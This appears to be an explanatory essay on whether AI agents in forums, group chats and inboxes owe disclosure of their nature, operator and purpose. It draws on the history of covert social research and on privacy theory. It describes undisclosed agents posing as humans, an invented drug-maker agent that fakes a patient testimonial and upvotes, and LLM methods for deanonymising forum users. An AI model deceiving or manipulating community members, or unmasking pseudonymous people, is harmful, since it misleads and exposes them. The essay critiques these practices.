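# Disclosure by AI agents that observe or take part in human communities

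## What undisclosed AI agents do and what they could disclose

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that takes actions online, such as reading, posting or buying, with little human direction at each step. Agents now work in forums, group chats, inboxes and markets that people set up to deal with one another, and readers often cannot tell whether a person or a program wrote a message. Disclosure means telling people that they are dealing with an AI, who it acts for, or what its purpose is. An agent's operator is the person or organisation that runs it or that it acts for. Most of the argument concerns what operators owe to people who never chose to deal with their software.

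Most AI agents do not seem to disclose by default that they are AI. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agents and found no documented default disclosure for 21 of them. The study relied on public documents and letters to developers and did not test the agents' behavior, so some of the 21 may well identify themselves in use.

### What makes a program an agent

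Researchers have not agreed on a definition of an AI agent. Staufer and colleagues included a system in their index only if it could work without continuous input from its user, break a broad goal into steps, change things outside the chat window and adapt to new tasks. In practice, they looked for at least three tool calls (uses of outside software, such as a browser or a mail program) without step-by-step instructions. *ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying agents, also requires memory that lasts from one interaction to the next. Memory matters in a community because an agent that has it can keep up one persona for months and combine what a member wrote in March with what she wrote in October.

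A scripted bot follows rules that its author wrote in advance, such as sending a set reply when a message contains a certain word. An out-of-office email works this way. The European Commission's (2026) guidelines on the transparency rules of the EU's AI Act do not cover such simple responders. An AI agent's model writes each message as it is needed, so the operator can't read them all in advance, as the author of a scripted bot can. An operator who wants the agent to identify itself therefore has to build that in beforehand.

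Scrapers copy web pages in bulk and don't interact with anyone. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) cites an estimate that scrapers collecting training data produced up to 32 times as much traffic in 2025 as agents acting for a user. An agent that only reads pages is hard to distinguish from a scraper, and a website's logs may not help. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) traced how AI systems fetch the pages they later draw on. For six of the 18 systems with usable data, some requests carried the name of an ordinary browser. Staufer and colleagues found six agents in their index that do much the same.

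A website's owner can look for subtler signs, such as the timing of requests, technical details of the connection and behaviour on the page. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) describes a classifier that used these signs to separate agents, crawlers and humans with 100% accuracy. The researchers tested it with six agent frameworks on their own test site, and the human sessions came from a laptop of theirs, which may have made humans easier to identify than they would be elsewhere. Only the site's owner can run such a test, because the other people in the conversation see just a username and some text.

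A person who asks a chatbot to tidy up a post about her own illness is still the one describing it. The European Commission's test is whether humans control the text. AI text needs no disclosure if humans have properly reviewed it and sent it as the main parties to the conversation, but the mere possibility of human review is not enough. By this test, an AI agent's posts would probably still need disclosure if an employee approved hundreds of them an hour without reading them.

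### Reading, asking and taking part

What an agent does in a community varies by how far it involves itself.

Passive observation is reading or recording what people say without addressing them. It does not change the conversation, but it may affect the people in it, for example if an insurer is doing the recording.

Elicitation is asking questions or making remarks to draw out information. Some operators prefer it because it produces statements that people would not otherwise have made. Bossi, Saccani and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Automated Cyber Threat Intelligence Elicitation in Underground Forums* that monitoring alone now misses too much, so they built an agent that questions people on hacking forums.

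Participation is posting, voting, trading or conversing as a member of the community would. An agent that participates adds to what other members read and count, even if it never holds a conversation. *AI bots are now trying to sabotage public health policies* (Sarwar, 2026) reports what researchers call the first documented case of large-scale bot interference in a formal public health consultation. Officials hold these consultations to learn what the public thinks, so every false response distorts the result.

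Observation, elicitation and participation overlap in practice. A question on a forum is also a post, and an agent seeking frank answers may first have to spend weeks behaving like a regular member. The three are still worth distinguishing because people object to each for different reasons. They object to observation because of where their words end up. They can add that they would have kept quiet had they known who was asking, in the case of elicitation, or that someone has tampered with their beliefs about their peers, in the case of participation.

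### Nature, operator and purpose

An agent can disclose three things: its nature (that it is an AI and not a human), its operator (for whom it acts), and its purpose (what it is there to do and what happens to the information it collects). People tend to treat these as one thing, a "label", but a label can disclose any one of them without the others.

An AI agent can disclose its nature and purpose without disclosing who created it. Koebler (2026), in *There’s a 100% Chance AI Agents Are Already Ruining the Internet*, describes an email to the news site 404 Media from Kudzu, an agent that ran on somebody's laptop. The subject line ended with "automated" in brackets, and the text explained that Kudzu's creator had given it the task of earning money. Koebler's account doesn't identify the creator.

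Political text messages can show which campaign they serve without disclosing that an AI is writing them. Javaid (2026), in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, reports that AI platforms train bots to sound like a candidate, hold thousands of personal conversations at once and gather data on what each voter wants, which then shapes later campaign messages. A voter may not realise that no human is reading her reply, or that it will be used to shape later messages.

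People can also hide an employer and an aim without AI, as paid reviewers do. This is one reason to doubt that a rule requiring agents to say "I am an AI" could be enough. The European Commission says developers must design agents to disclose both that they are artificial and on whose behalf they act, since people need to know who has delegated authority and who is responsible for the consequences. Neither requirement covers the agent's purpose. An agent could meet both by introducing itself as a named company's AI assistant, without disclosing that it records everything for the marketing department.

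### Who runs them

The operators have little in common beyond the technology:

- Researchers at the University of Zurich ran undisclosed accounts on the Reddit debating forum r/ChangeMyView, and Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, found that 42.9% of the comments they analysed claimed a personal identity of some kind.
- Marketers for peptide and hormone-therapy firms have been posting covertly in a Reddit community on self-experimentation so that chatbots will pick up their claims, according to moderators cited by Koebler (2026), in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (people, agents or both may have written the posts).
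- A company called iLands hosts agents that email strangers to offer paid work, often calling themselves agents while leaving it unclear who set them up, as Koebler (2026), in *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide*, reports.
- Police departments near the US border with Mexico have paid for AI personas that talk to suspected traffickers and also to "college protesters", according to 404 Media's *This ‘College Protester’ Isn’t Real. It’s an AI-Powered Undercover Bot for Cops*.
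- Kudzu's creator looks like a hobbyist, and an unlucky one: by the agent's own account, the project spent $147.17 on computing and earned nothing.
- The campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, used AI chatbots to text voters before the November 2026 election, as CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* recounts.

The police would say that disclosure makes an undercover agent useless, and the Zurich team could say something similar about its experiment. A seller of peptides has no comparable excuse. But members of a community see only the account, so they cannot know which of these operators is behind it.

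### The patients' forum

An invented example illustrates these distinctions. A drug maker sells a tablet for a chronic illness. People with that illness run a forum where they compare treatments under pseudonyms, and anyone with an email address can register. The company wants to know why patients stop taking its tablet, so it deploys an AI agent on the forum.

At first the agent only reads. It goes through every thread and records side effects, doses and reasons for stopping treatment. Members think they are writing for other patients, relatives and the occasional passer-by. They don't know the agent is there, because nothing on the page shows it. Most would probably admit, if asked, that strangers can read the forum, but they do not have in mind a reader that files every post and reports to the maker of their medicine.

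Some months later the agent starts to ask questions. Under a neutral username it writes, "Has anyone stopped because of the nausea? How long did you give it?" The agent has stated nothing false, but members infer from the setting that a patient or a worried relative is asking, and that their answers will help that person decide. One woman replies that she halved her dose without telling her doctor. She had never mentioned this on the forum, so the agent could not have learned it by reading posts.

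In the last stage, the agent poses as a patient. It writes that it switched to the company's tablet in the spring and that the nausea passed after two weeks, and it upvotes other posts that praise the drug. Members believe that someone with their illness took this tablet and got better, and some may ask their doctors for it.

Suppose the company adds a label to the account when the agent starts asking questions. If the label is only "automated account", members learn the agent's nature but may take it for a tool that the moderators installed. If the label also includes the company's name, they know whose agent it is but could easily mistake it for a help desk. The woman who halved her dose also needs to know the agent's purpose, which is to collect answers that the company records and uses to sell more tablets. In the last stage, disclosing the agent's nature would be enough to discredit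 the fake testimonial, because nobody believes that software took a tablet and felt better, but members would still need the company's name to make sense of the votes. While the agent only reads, it has no post to label, so a notice would have to go on the forum's front page or to its moderators.

### What a disclosure norm has to settle

Any disclosure norm has to specify which activity triggers the duty. The European Commission ties it to interaction, meaning a two-way exchange, including one that begins with AI content "eliciting a human response". Systems that only collect data passively are not covered. In the forum example, the duty would begin with the question about nausea, and the months of reading before it would not trigger the duty. Someone who cares mainly about privacy would start the duty earlier, when recording begins, while someone more concerned with fraud might wait for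 the first false statement.

The norm also has to specify who must disclose, since several companies are usually involved. One firm trains the model, another may turn it into an agent, the drug maker wants the results, and an advertising agency may do the daily work. The European Commission distinguishes providers, who develop a system or put it into service under their own name, from deployers, who decide what to use it for. Providers have the duty to make an agent identify itself. A drug maker that built the agent in-house would be a provider. If it instead hired an agency and made no decisions about whether or how the agency used AI, it would be neither a provider nor a deployer, which gives companies a reason to ask few questions. A forum that only carries the posts is not a deployer either. Commercial practice differs from the Commission's approach. Staufer and colleagues found that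 platforms on which businesses build their own agents generally leave disclosure to the business that deploys them.

The norm also has to specify who is owed disclosure. The woman who answered the question has the clearest claim, but members who only read the thread may also act on what they read, and the moderators are responsible for the forum. None of these people see technical forms of identification, which are addressed to websites. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, for instance, signs its requests cryptographically so that a website can verify where they come from, and *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* calls for agents to identify themselves and the people they act for so that sites can block those that don't. The European Commission treats machine-readable marks that people cannot perceive as insufficient on their own. The peptide posts suggest that disclosure may also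 be owed to people who never visit the forum. They might ask a chatbot about the tablet a year later and get the fake patient's recovery as part of the answer, and they would not see a label on the forum account unless the chatbot included it.

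## Covert observation and deception studies before AI

Social scientists joined groups under false pretences long before software could, and since the 1960s they have argued about whether covert research and deception studies are acceptable. In covert research, people do not know that anyone is studying them. In a deception study, they know they are taking part in research but have a false idea of its purpose, its procedures or the researcher. Yanow and Schwartz-Shea (2018) draw this distinction in *Framing "Deception" and "Covertness" in Research* and defend some uses of both practices. The distinction affects whether a researcher can tell people the truth afterwards. A psychologist can do so before a volunteer leaves the laboratory, but a covert observer may not even know the names of the people she watched.

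### Three studies of people who did not know

In late 1954 the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed that extraterrestrials sent her messages. The messages predicted that a great flood would come on December 21 and that a flying saucer would rescue her followers. The psychologists wanted to see what committed people do when events prove them wrong, so they and their paid observers posed as believers. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) they reported that the group decided its own goodness had stopped the flood, and that members who had avoided publicity began to seek converts. The book helped launch the theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people work to reduce the discomfort of clashing beliefs. Kelly (2025) argues in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* that the finding is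 false, citing the observers' own conduct as part of the evidence.

Laud Humphreys, a doctoral student in sociology, spent two years in the 1960s observing men having sex with each other in park toilets, when sex between men was illegal. He served as lookout and warned the men of approaching police cars. He told a dozen of them that he was a researcher, which led to hundreds of hours of interviews. He also wrote down licence plates, posed as a market researcher to get access to vehicle registers from friendly police officers, and matched the plates to names and addresses. A year later he changed his appearance and visited the men at home as an interviewer for a health survey.

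His book, *Tearoom Trade* (1970), showed that many of the men were married and socially integrated, according to EBSCO's *Laud Humphreys*. Yanow and Schwartz-Shea credit the book with helping to persuade police departments to stop spending resources on these arrests. Some of his colleagues nonetheless petitioned the university's president to rescind his degree. The home visits drew the most criticism. According to LibreTexts' *An Ethical Controversy*, even people who accepted the watching because it took place in public facilities objected to the survey's false pretences and to how he had found the addresses.

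The psychologist David Rosenhan and seven others went to 12 American psychiatric hospitals, complained of hearing voices, and behaved normally once admitted. In *On Being Sane in Insane Places* (1973) he reported that no staff member had detected any of them and that their stays averaged 19 days. A sceptical hospital then challenged him to send more impostors. Over three months its staff assessed 193 new patients. For 41 of them, at least one staff member was highly confident that the patient was an impostor, although Rosenhan had sent none.

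Later research has cast doubt on Rosenhan's report. Susannah Cahalan, a journalist, found hospital records in which he had described worse symptoms than he published, including suicidal thoughts, which would have made admitting him a sensible decision. In *The Great Pretender* (2019), she writes that she could trace only two of the other pseudopatients. One of them had liked his hospital, and Rosenhan had left his experience out of the results. Rosenhan had concealed the hospitals' names to protect them, which made his claims very hard to check for decades.

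### Milgram, Baumrind and Facebook

Stanley Milgram's subjects knew they were in a study but not what it was about. In the early 1960s he paid volunteers $4 for an hour of what he described as research on punishment and learning. A man in a lab coat told each volunteer to give electric shocks to a "learner", who was a trained confederate and received no shocks. In 11 of 23 versions of the experiment, at least half the subjects went up to the highest shock level, even after the learner had begun to scream or bang on the wall.

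The psychologist Diana Baumrind objected in 1964 that Milgram had put people under stress they had not agreed to. She argued that people in a laboratory trust and depend on the experimenter, so they are badly placed to protect themselves, and that what they learn about their own conduct may stay with them. She did not believe what she called Milgram's "casual assurance" that the stress had gone by the time they left.

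Milgram replied to Baumrind that he had debriefed every subject, meaning that he explained the deception and the reasons for it afterwards. He had let subjects meet the unharmed learner, told those who obeyed that their behaviour was normal, and later sent everyone a report and a questionnaire. About 84% of those who replied were glad they had taken part, and about 1% were sorry. A psychiatrist who interviewed 32 of the subjects found no sign of harm. Milgram added that Baumrind was judging his procedure by its result, and that nobody had expected so many people to obey.

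This answers the concern about lasting harm reasonably well, but the concern about consent only weakly. People who have just learned something ugly about themselves have a motive to call the experience worthwhile, and approving of an experiment afterwards is different from consenting to it. Yanow and Schwartz-Shea, who largely defend Milgram, concede that research in his archive has cast doubt on how thoroughly he debriefed people. In private notes, Milgram described several of the experiments as "just about on the borderline" of what is ethical.

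For a week in January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users who had not volunteered for an experiment. Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one such word from a standard list. For some users, each positive post had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out of the feed, and for others, each negative post did. Adam Kramer of Facebook and two academics, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, published the results in 2014 as *Experimental Evidence of Massive-Scale Emotional Contagion Through Social Networks*. When users saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. When they saw fewer negative posts, the share of negative words fell by 0.07 points and the share of positive words rose by 0.06 points.

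The paper treated acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. Cornell University, where Hancock worked, decided that its ethics committee did not need to review the study because Facebook had run the experiment. After a public outcry, the journal published an expression of concern about consent and the lack of a way to opt out, but noted that Facebook, as a private company, had no duty to follow the federal rules on research. The average effect was tiny, but Facebook could not have known that before running the experiment, and an average over hundreds of thousands of people is weak evidence of how the most fragile of them were affected.

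### Erikson's case against disguise

Three years after Baumrind's article, the sociologist Kai Erikson set out the standard case against covert fieldwork in *A Comment on Disguised Observation in Sociology* (1967). He proposed that sociologists should not deliberately misrepresent their identity to enter a private domain otherwise closed to them, and should not deliberately misrepresent the character of their research. These rules still allow a sociologist to watch strangers in a public square.

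Erikson argued that people in a private setting get to decide whom they admit, and that what they say depends on who they think is listening. A disguised researcher takes that decision away from them and exposes them to harm that he cannot foresee. Someone who agrees to be a subject has at least accepted some risk, whereas a covert observer chooses the risk for others while knowing little about their lives. Disguise also harms other researchers, because sociology depends on people's cooperation and each exposed disguise gives them a reason to refuse the next sociologist. Erikson also doubted the findings, because an observer in disguise has trouble telling how he has affected what he sees.

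The premise about private domains holds even if nobody finds out about the study, but the premise about later research applies only if the study is exposed, which does happen. In *The Case of the Invisible Experimenter(s)*, Medin retells how boys at a summer camp in 1953 worked out that the staff, who were really psychologists, were causing their troubles. The boys mutinied and the researchers stopped the study.

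The premise about harm is the hardest to test. Yanow and Schwartz-Shea find no evidence that Humphreys hurt any of the men, and they suggest that the outrage over covert fieldwork comes mostly from readers. But a man who recognised himself in *Tearoom Trade* could hardly have complained without exposing himself, so the lack of complaints is poor evidence that nobody was harmed. Yanow and Schwartz-Shea also say that nobody has studied the harms of fieldwork systematically.

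### Denzin's reply and the groups nobody can study openly

The sociologist Norman Denzin replied in *On the Ethics of Disguised Observation* (1968). He argued that sociologists may observe anyone in any setting if the purpose is scientific and the method does no unnecessary harm. He doubted that anyone could separate private from public domains as cleanly as Erikson's rule required. He also pointed out that everybody wears masks, including sociologists, so it is hard to say which presentation of oneself is the disguise. Quality Research International cites David Hargreaves, who had made the related point a year earlier that some deception is inevitable in any participant observation.

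Denzin's point about masks is true but only weakly supports his argument, because people who hide their politics from workmates are not usually taking notes on them for publication. His test of unnecessary harm requires researchers to make a forecast that Erikson thought they could not make, and it leaves them to judge their own conduct.

A better argument for covert work is that some groups can't be studied any other way. Rosenhan called his concealment "distasteful" but necessary, since staff who expected impostors would have looked for them. If Humphreys had asked for consent in the toilets, he would have ended the activity he had come to observe. If researchers never do such work, the public may never learn how hospitals treat patients or whom the police are arresting.

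Researchers who say there was "no other way" to do a covert study often had a slower or harder way. Humphreys found a dozen men who would talk to him openly, and he estimated that finding more would take "another year or so". He also thought that each new contact put that person at risk of exposure, which is a better reason than the delay. Richard Leo, a criminologist, negotiated for two years to watch police interrogations as a declared researcher. Even then, he cut his hair, shaved off his beard and feigned conservative politics until the detectives trusted him. His work on false confessions later reached the US Supreme Court. In an exchange with Leo in the 1990s, Erikson argued that Leo had lied repeatedly about himself and should have given up the study if it required that.

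Erikson and Leo disagree about whether valuable knowledge can ever justify lying to the people who supply it, and more facts about the detectives would not settle the disagreement. Yanow and Schwartz-Shea side with Leo and emphasize power. Researchers who study police or psychiatrists are usually less powerful than their subjects, who have an interest in keeping them out. On this view, disguise is easiest to justify when the subjects are powerful. Humphreys's study is hard to judge by this standard because his subjects were vulnerable, but he defended the work as a challenge to the way the state treated them.

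### How the observers changed the doomsday group

Festinger's team said that they had tried to influence Martin's followers as little as possible. Riecken, in *Unidentified Interviewer*, likewise described observers who tried to pass as ordinary members while minimising their effect on the group. The team admitted some slips in its 1956 book. At one meeting, Martin more or less demanded that a researcher lead. The researcher suggested silent meditation, and during the silence a member acted as a medium for the first time. A hired observer also told the researchers about an unadvertised meeting, and when they asked to visit on the same days, Martin took their foreknowledge as supernatural. Medin, who relied on the published account, thought that the observers' overall effect was probably minor.

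Kelly has since read the team's notes in Festinger's unsealed papers, which make Medin's judgement hard to defend. The group called Riecken "Brother Henry" and looked to him for revelations. When no saucer came on the night of the prophecy, he pressed members to admit the failure and mocked Martin's first attempt to explain it. He then went outside and told Charles Laughead, one of her closest followers, that he was struggling with his own faith. Laughead replied at length that he had given up too much to doubt, which Riecken took as confirmation of the theory. Riecken went back in and announced that his doubts were gone. Martin brightened, started writing, and produced the message that the flood had been called off.

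Another observer, Liz Williams, got into the group's Michigan branch by inventing a dream in which a luminous man saved her from a flood. Martin treated the arrival of Williams and a fellow observer as independent confirmation of her own prophecy. Williams later staged sessions of automatic writing for a member, pretending that extraterrestrials guided her hand.

The group was also very small, with perhaps ten core members and twenty or so sympathisers, according to the science blogger Neuroskeptic in *When Prophecy Failed*. Kelly names five observers besides the three authors, but they worked in two states, and one arrived only after the prophecy had failed.

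None of this proves that Martin would have given up without Riecken. She might have written a similar message an hour later. Nobody can now tell, because the man who was testing the theory helped to produce the scene that supported it. Kelly also argues from the notes that the group had been seeking converts all along and dropped the prophecy soon after it failed. The quick collapse is little disputed, since Neuroskeptic had already doubted the theory because the group broke up within weeks.

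The disguise also had effects beyond the study's subject. Laughead's sister feared that his children were being neglected, and a university psychologist came to the house to check. Williams, who was by then helping to care for the children, told the psychologist about the study and asked her to stop and speak to her boss. An administrator who knew of the research told her to drop the inquiry. This is a good example of Erikson's unforeseeable harm, because nobody planning a study of failed prophecy would have listed obstructing a child welfare check as a risk.

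### What professional codes permit

The professions adopted rules that fall between Erikson's position and Denzin's. The American Psychological Association's code permits deception only if the study has significant prospective value and no effective method without deception is feasible. Psychologists may not deceive people about anything likely to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must explain the deception as early as they can, at the latest when data collection ends, and let participants withdraw their data. When Jerry Burger repeated one of Milgram's experiments in 2009, he still deceived his subjects but stopped them at 150 volts, well before Milgram's subjects had shown the most distress.

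The same code allows some research without consent, including observation in natural settings. The work must not be likely to cause distress or harm, must protect confidentiality, and must not put people at risk of prosecution or damage to their jobs or reputations if their conduct became known. Humphreys' notes would have failed the last condition. US ethics committees can also grant a waiver of consent, which lets researchers run a study without asking its subjects first.

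Sociologists took longer to write rules for covert work, though they had done it in the field since the 1930s. Under conditions the American Sociological Association adopted in 1997, members may conceal their identity on rare occasions, if the research would otherwise be impracticable, the risk is minimal and an ethics committee approves. The British Sociological Association also accepts covert methods in some circumstances, such as when powerful or secretive interests keep researchers out. Under Canada's national policy, as revised in 2010, researchers who study an institution critically do not need its permission.

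These rules fit some of the classic cases poorly. Researchers can explain a deception afterwards only to people they can find, and Yanow and Schwartz-Shea point out that learning the truth might have distressed the men Humphreys visited. They also note that US rules require ethics committees to ignore the long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained, such as effects on public policy. Humphreys' strongest defence, the change in policing, could therefore not have counted in his favour. The codes also bind members of a profession, not companies in general, so they did not bind Facebook.

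### A human researcher on the patients' forum

Suppose the drug maker had hired a sociologist to do what its agent does on the patients' forum. As long as she only reads, she tells nobody anything false. Erikson's rule about private domains may still apply, because members write for one another, even though anyone can register. (Whether an open forum is a public place is a separate dispute.) Denzin would let her read if her purpose were scientific. Under the psychologists' code, the answer would depend on whether anyone could trace a post back to a patient who had, for example, hidden her illness from an employer.

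Her question about nausea is harder to defend. She knows that members take her for a patient and relies on it, which is deception by omission even though each word is true. To justify it under the codes, she would have to show that asking openly would fail. The company could post a survey under its own name, with the moderators' agreement. It might get fewer frank answers, and the woman who halved her dose might have said nothing. But Humphreys got a dozen men to talk openly about acts for which the police could have arrested them, so it seems unlikely that no patient would discuss a side effect. The argument from power doesn't help her either, because the company is the powerful party, and a patient who slipped into its sales meetings to learn what it knew about nausea would have a better claim.

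The woman's answer also gives the sociologist a dilemma like the one in the Laughead house. Somebody should probably urge the woman to talk to her doctor. If the sociologist does it as a fellow patient, she is giving medical advice under a false identity. If she says who she is, she loses her cover. If she keeps quiet, she protects her data, but the woman may not get the advice.

Posing as a patient who got better fails even Denzin's test, because the purpose is to sell tablets. It would also spoil the research. Williams' invented dream impressed Martin because it seemed to come from an independent witness, and a story about nausea that passed after two weeks would impress members for the same reason. Some would keep taking the tablet because of the story and report how they got on, so the sociologist would be recording the effects of her own story. If she admitted the deception at the end,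 she could write to the members who had replied to her, but not to those who had read the thread and left.

A human doing this work also faces limits that Erikson and Denzin could take for granted. Festinger's team used eight people to observe a group of about thirty. Leo wrote that he felt uncomfortable conning detectives he had set out to befriend. The sociologist can probably pose as one or two patients for a few months before she contradicts herself, gets bored or has second thoughts.

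## Agents that only read: forums, group chats and meetings

An AI agent that reads a forum without posting makes no false statements, so its operator has a decent case for not disclosing it. People who post on an open page have chosen to let strangers read it. Human readers don't announce themselves, and few people think they should. Researchers, who work under stricter rules than companies, may often observe public behaviour without asking permission. European legislators seem to agree, since the AI Act's disclosure duty doesn't cover systems that only collect data passively.

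This argument works fairly well for a person browsing casually, but it is much weaker for software that reads every post, keeps a copy and can often work out who wrote it.

### What the research rules exempt

In the US, federally funded research on people comes under the Common Rule, which normally requires informed consent and review by an ethics committee, as UNC-Chapel Hill's *Final (Revised) Common Rule* explains. The rule exempts studies that only observe public behaviour, even if the researcher makes recordings. According to the text in the U.S. Army Medical Research and Development Command's *Exemptions 45 CFR 46 104*, a study must also meet at least one of a short list of conditions:

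- The researcher records the information in a way that does not let anyone readily identify the subjects, either directly or through linked identifiers.
- Disclosing what people said or did would not put them at risk of legal liability or damage their finances, job prospects, education or reputation.
- The records do identify people, but an ethics committee has carried out a limited review of how the researcher protects their privacy.

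The exemption does not cover private places. The University of Michigan's *Exemption 2 tips and examples* (2024) defines public behaviour as behaviour in a place, such as a street or park, where people have no expectation of privacy and an observer needs no special permission. In research on children, the observer also may not take part in the activity, as the Social Security Administration's version of the rule specifies.

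The US health department introduced the exemption in 1981 because it judged that research of this kind normally presents little or no risk (HHS, 1981). That was a reasonable assumption about researchers taking notes in public places. An AI agent that stores posts word for word under usernames probably fails the condition on identification, because anyone can paste a sentence into a search engine and find the account. On a patients' forum it may also fail the condition on harm, since a post about an illness could lead to someone losing their job. Without the exemption, the research would need committee review, but a company that pays for its own market research has no duty under the Common Rule to arrange one.

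### Whether an open page is a public place

The comparison with a park is doubtful, because in a park you can see roughly who is near enough to hear you. Online, "visibility does not necessarily imply consent", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internet Research Ethics* puts it, and people may expect some privacy even on an open page. *Internet mediated research*, guidance from Britain's public research funder, UKRI, warns that some people, including children, may not understand the implications of posting.

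The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) that information carries the norms of the setting in which someone shared it, which explains how a person can have a privacy interest in something she has told a crowd. Some of these norms govern what it is appropriate to reveal in that setting, and others govern who may pass it on to whom. In an example from Zimmer's *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* (2005), a doctor may describe a patient's symptoms to a colleague to help with a diagnosis, but may not give the patient's name. The lecture slides *Contextual integrity* list five things to consider when applying the theory: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is and on what terms it is shared. A change in any of these can breach the norms.

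Members of the patients' forum describe side effects so that other patients can learn from them. When the drug maker's agent copies a description into a company database, the information and the person it concerns stay the same, but the recipient and the terms of sharing change. Nissenbaum would therefore see a possible breach of privacy, even though anyone could read the page.

The theory has problems. Forum members may disagree about what the norms are, and a new kind of site may not have any yet. The theory also tends to favour existing practice, which may be bad. In later work Nissenbaum allows a new flow of information to override an old norm if it serves the purposes of the setting better. A drug maker could use this to defend a search for dangerous side effects, which would help patients, but probably not a search for sales arguments. According to *The danger of contextual integrity*,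 a critique, the theory is now perhaps the dominant one of privacy among policy-oriented scholars in law and computer science, while US state privacy laws still rely mostly on giving people notice and a choice.

The Association of Internet Researchers (AoIR), an academic society, takes a similar position in its ethics guidelines, first published in 2002 and revised in 2012. AoIR (2019) announced a supplement that also covers big data and AI. Under the guidelines, researchers should consider what the people on a site expect, how vulnerable they are and what could happen if someone traced a quotation back to its author, rather than classify the site as public or private. According to the 2012 edition, people may know their words are public and still expect limits on how others use them. A forum for people with a chronic illness calls for a lot of caution on all these points. But the guidelines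 are advice to academics, and a company can ignore them.

### What an AI reader can work out

A human visitor reads a few threads and forgets most of them, but an AI agent can read ten years of posts and combine what one person wrote in many different places. The Zurich researchers' software did this with Reddit users' past comments to guess their age and politics.

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI can identify the people behind pseudonymous forum accounts. The team chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, so the results could be checked. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed names, handles and links. An AI agent then searched the web for the person behind the summary. It named 226 of the 338 correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and generally declined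 to guess the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, whereas Humphreys had needed help from the police to identify people.

The team also tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to their owners' accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News, using a fixed sequence of steps. A model extracted biographical details from the posts, a similarity search picked the 100 closest accounts, and further models chose the best match and rated their confidence in it. When the researchers set the confidence threshold so that 99% of the answers were right, the system found 45.1% of the accounts. An older statistical method found 0.1%.

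People who publish their own identity are probably less careful than people who are hiding an illness, and Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their success rates may be too high for this reason. They also tested the agent on one group whose identities really were hidden, 33 scientists whose interviews Anthropic had published without names. It seems to have identified nine of them and misidentified two others, though scientists who describe their own research are easy to identify.

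People who write more are much easier to match across accounts, and a regular on a patients' forum may have written hundreds of posts. In a test on Reddit users who discussed films, the researchers split each person's comments into two accounts and had the system match them. At a threshold where 90% of its answers were right, it matched 3.1% of people who had mentioned one film in both accounts and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

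An agent can learn a lot about someone without knowing their name. In *GraphProfiler*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) inferred the age and sex of 208 real Reddit users from 93,591 comments with 84.6% accuracy, after filtering out comments that gave the answer away. In tests on invented users, their system also inferred income, occupation and place of birth, among other things. It did not infer illness, but members of a patients' forum state their illness themselves, so an agent reading the forum would lack only a name or an employer.

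People can't easily protect themselves by being careful. In the Reddit test, the system typically cited only about 3% of a user's comments as evidence for an inference, and the user would have to guess which ones. *What Your Posts Reveal* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a delivery screenshot, a nearby restaurant and a regular train station, which together can narrow down where someone lives. This also poses a problem for contextual integrity, whose norms apply to information with a recognisable meaning. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) discusses the problem using bare GPS coordinates, which seem to mean nothing until someone interprets them.

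A promise to anonymise the posts would not help much either. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) wrote 822 artificial interviews based on real people and asked AI models to identify the people. The best models named 47% to 48% of them. They then masked the names of all people, places and organisations in a sample of the interviews whose subjects AI could identify, and at least one model still identified 85.3% of those subjects. Telling the models to respect privacy cut their accuracy from 75.1% to 21.6%, but in 37% of the answers that withheld the name, the model had already come across it in its search.

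The case for notice depends mostly on what the company operating the agent keeps about individuals, which nobody outside the company can check. An agent that counts mentions of nausea and then discards the posts does very little to anyone, even if it could have identified the people who wrote them. Search engines have read and stored nearly everything for decades without notifying anyone, but they are a weak precedent because they return pages that match a query and don't normally compile a file on each author for one interested company. A site's owner can also ask them not to read the site.

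### Forums with and without a login

Requiring every automated reader on a fully open forum to introduce itself to every member would be excessive. An operator that keeps only totals can reasonably give no notice, but one that keeps records of individuals should post a notice where members will see it, such as on the front page.

Silent reading is harder to justify on a forum that requires an account. Ethics reviewers at Colorado College treat public posts on X as probably public, but posts in closed groups and on subscription-only forums as probably private. A free account that takes a minute to open keeps out very few people, so it would be odd to give it the same weight as a paid subscription. Still, members can expect their posts not to turn up in a web search. The operator also has to register the agent, which usually means accepting the forum's rules and sometimes answering a question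 such as "What is your connection to this illness?" A false answer would break Erikson's rule against misrepresenting oneself to enter a private domain, even if the agent never posts.

### Group chats

Members of an invitation-only group chat can see who else is in it, and they write for those people. Whoever adds an AI agent changes the audience, so that person should tell everyone before the agent starts reading. Listing the agent as a member is not enough if its name looks like a person's.

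An agent that reads through one member's own account is harder to notice because no new name appears. A California lawsuit, *Thele v. Google*, concerns something close to this. The plaintiffs say that Google switched on its Gemini AI by default in Gmail, Chat and Meet and let it analyse private messages. Bleicher and Landis (2026) report in *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* that the court dismissed the complaint in July 2026 because the plaintiffs had not identified any personal information that Gemini actually accessed or any concrete harm. The plaintiffs have since amended it. The court also refused to consider an injunction, since the plaintiffs could turn the features off. That is a fair answer to an account holder, but her friends can't change the settings on her account.

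Members of a chat already show it to a spouse or forward messages, but they usually know when they are breaking a confidence, and they rarely forward the whole conversation every day.
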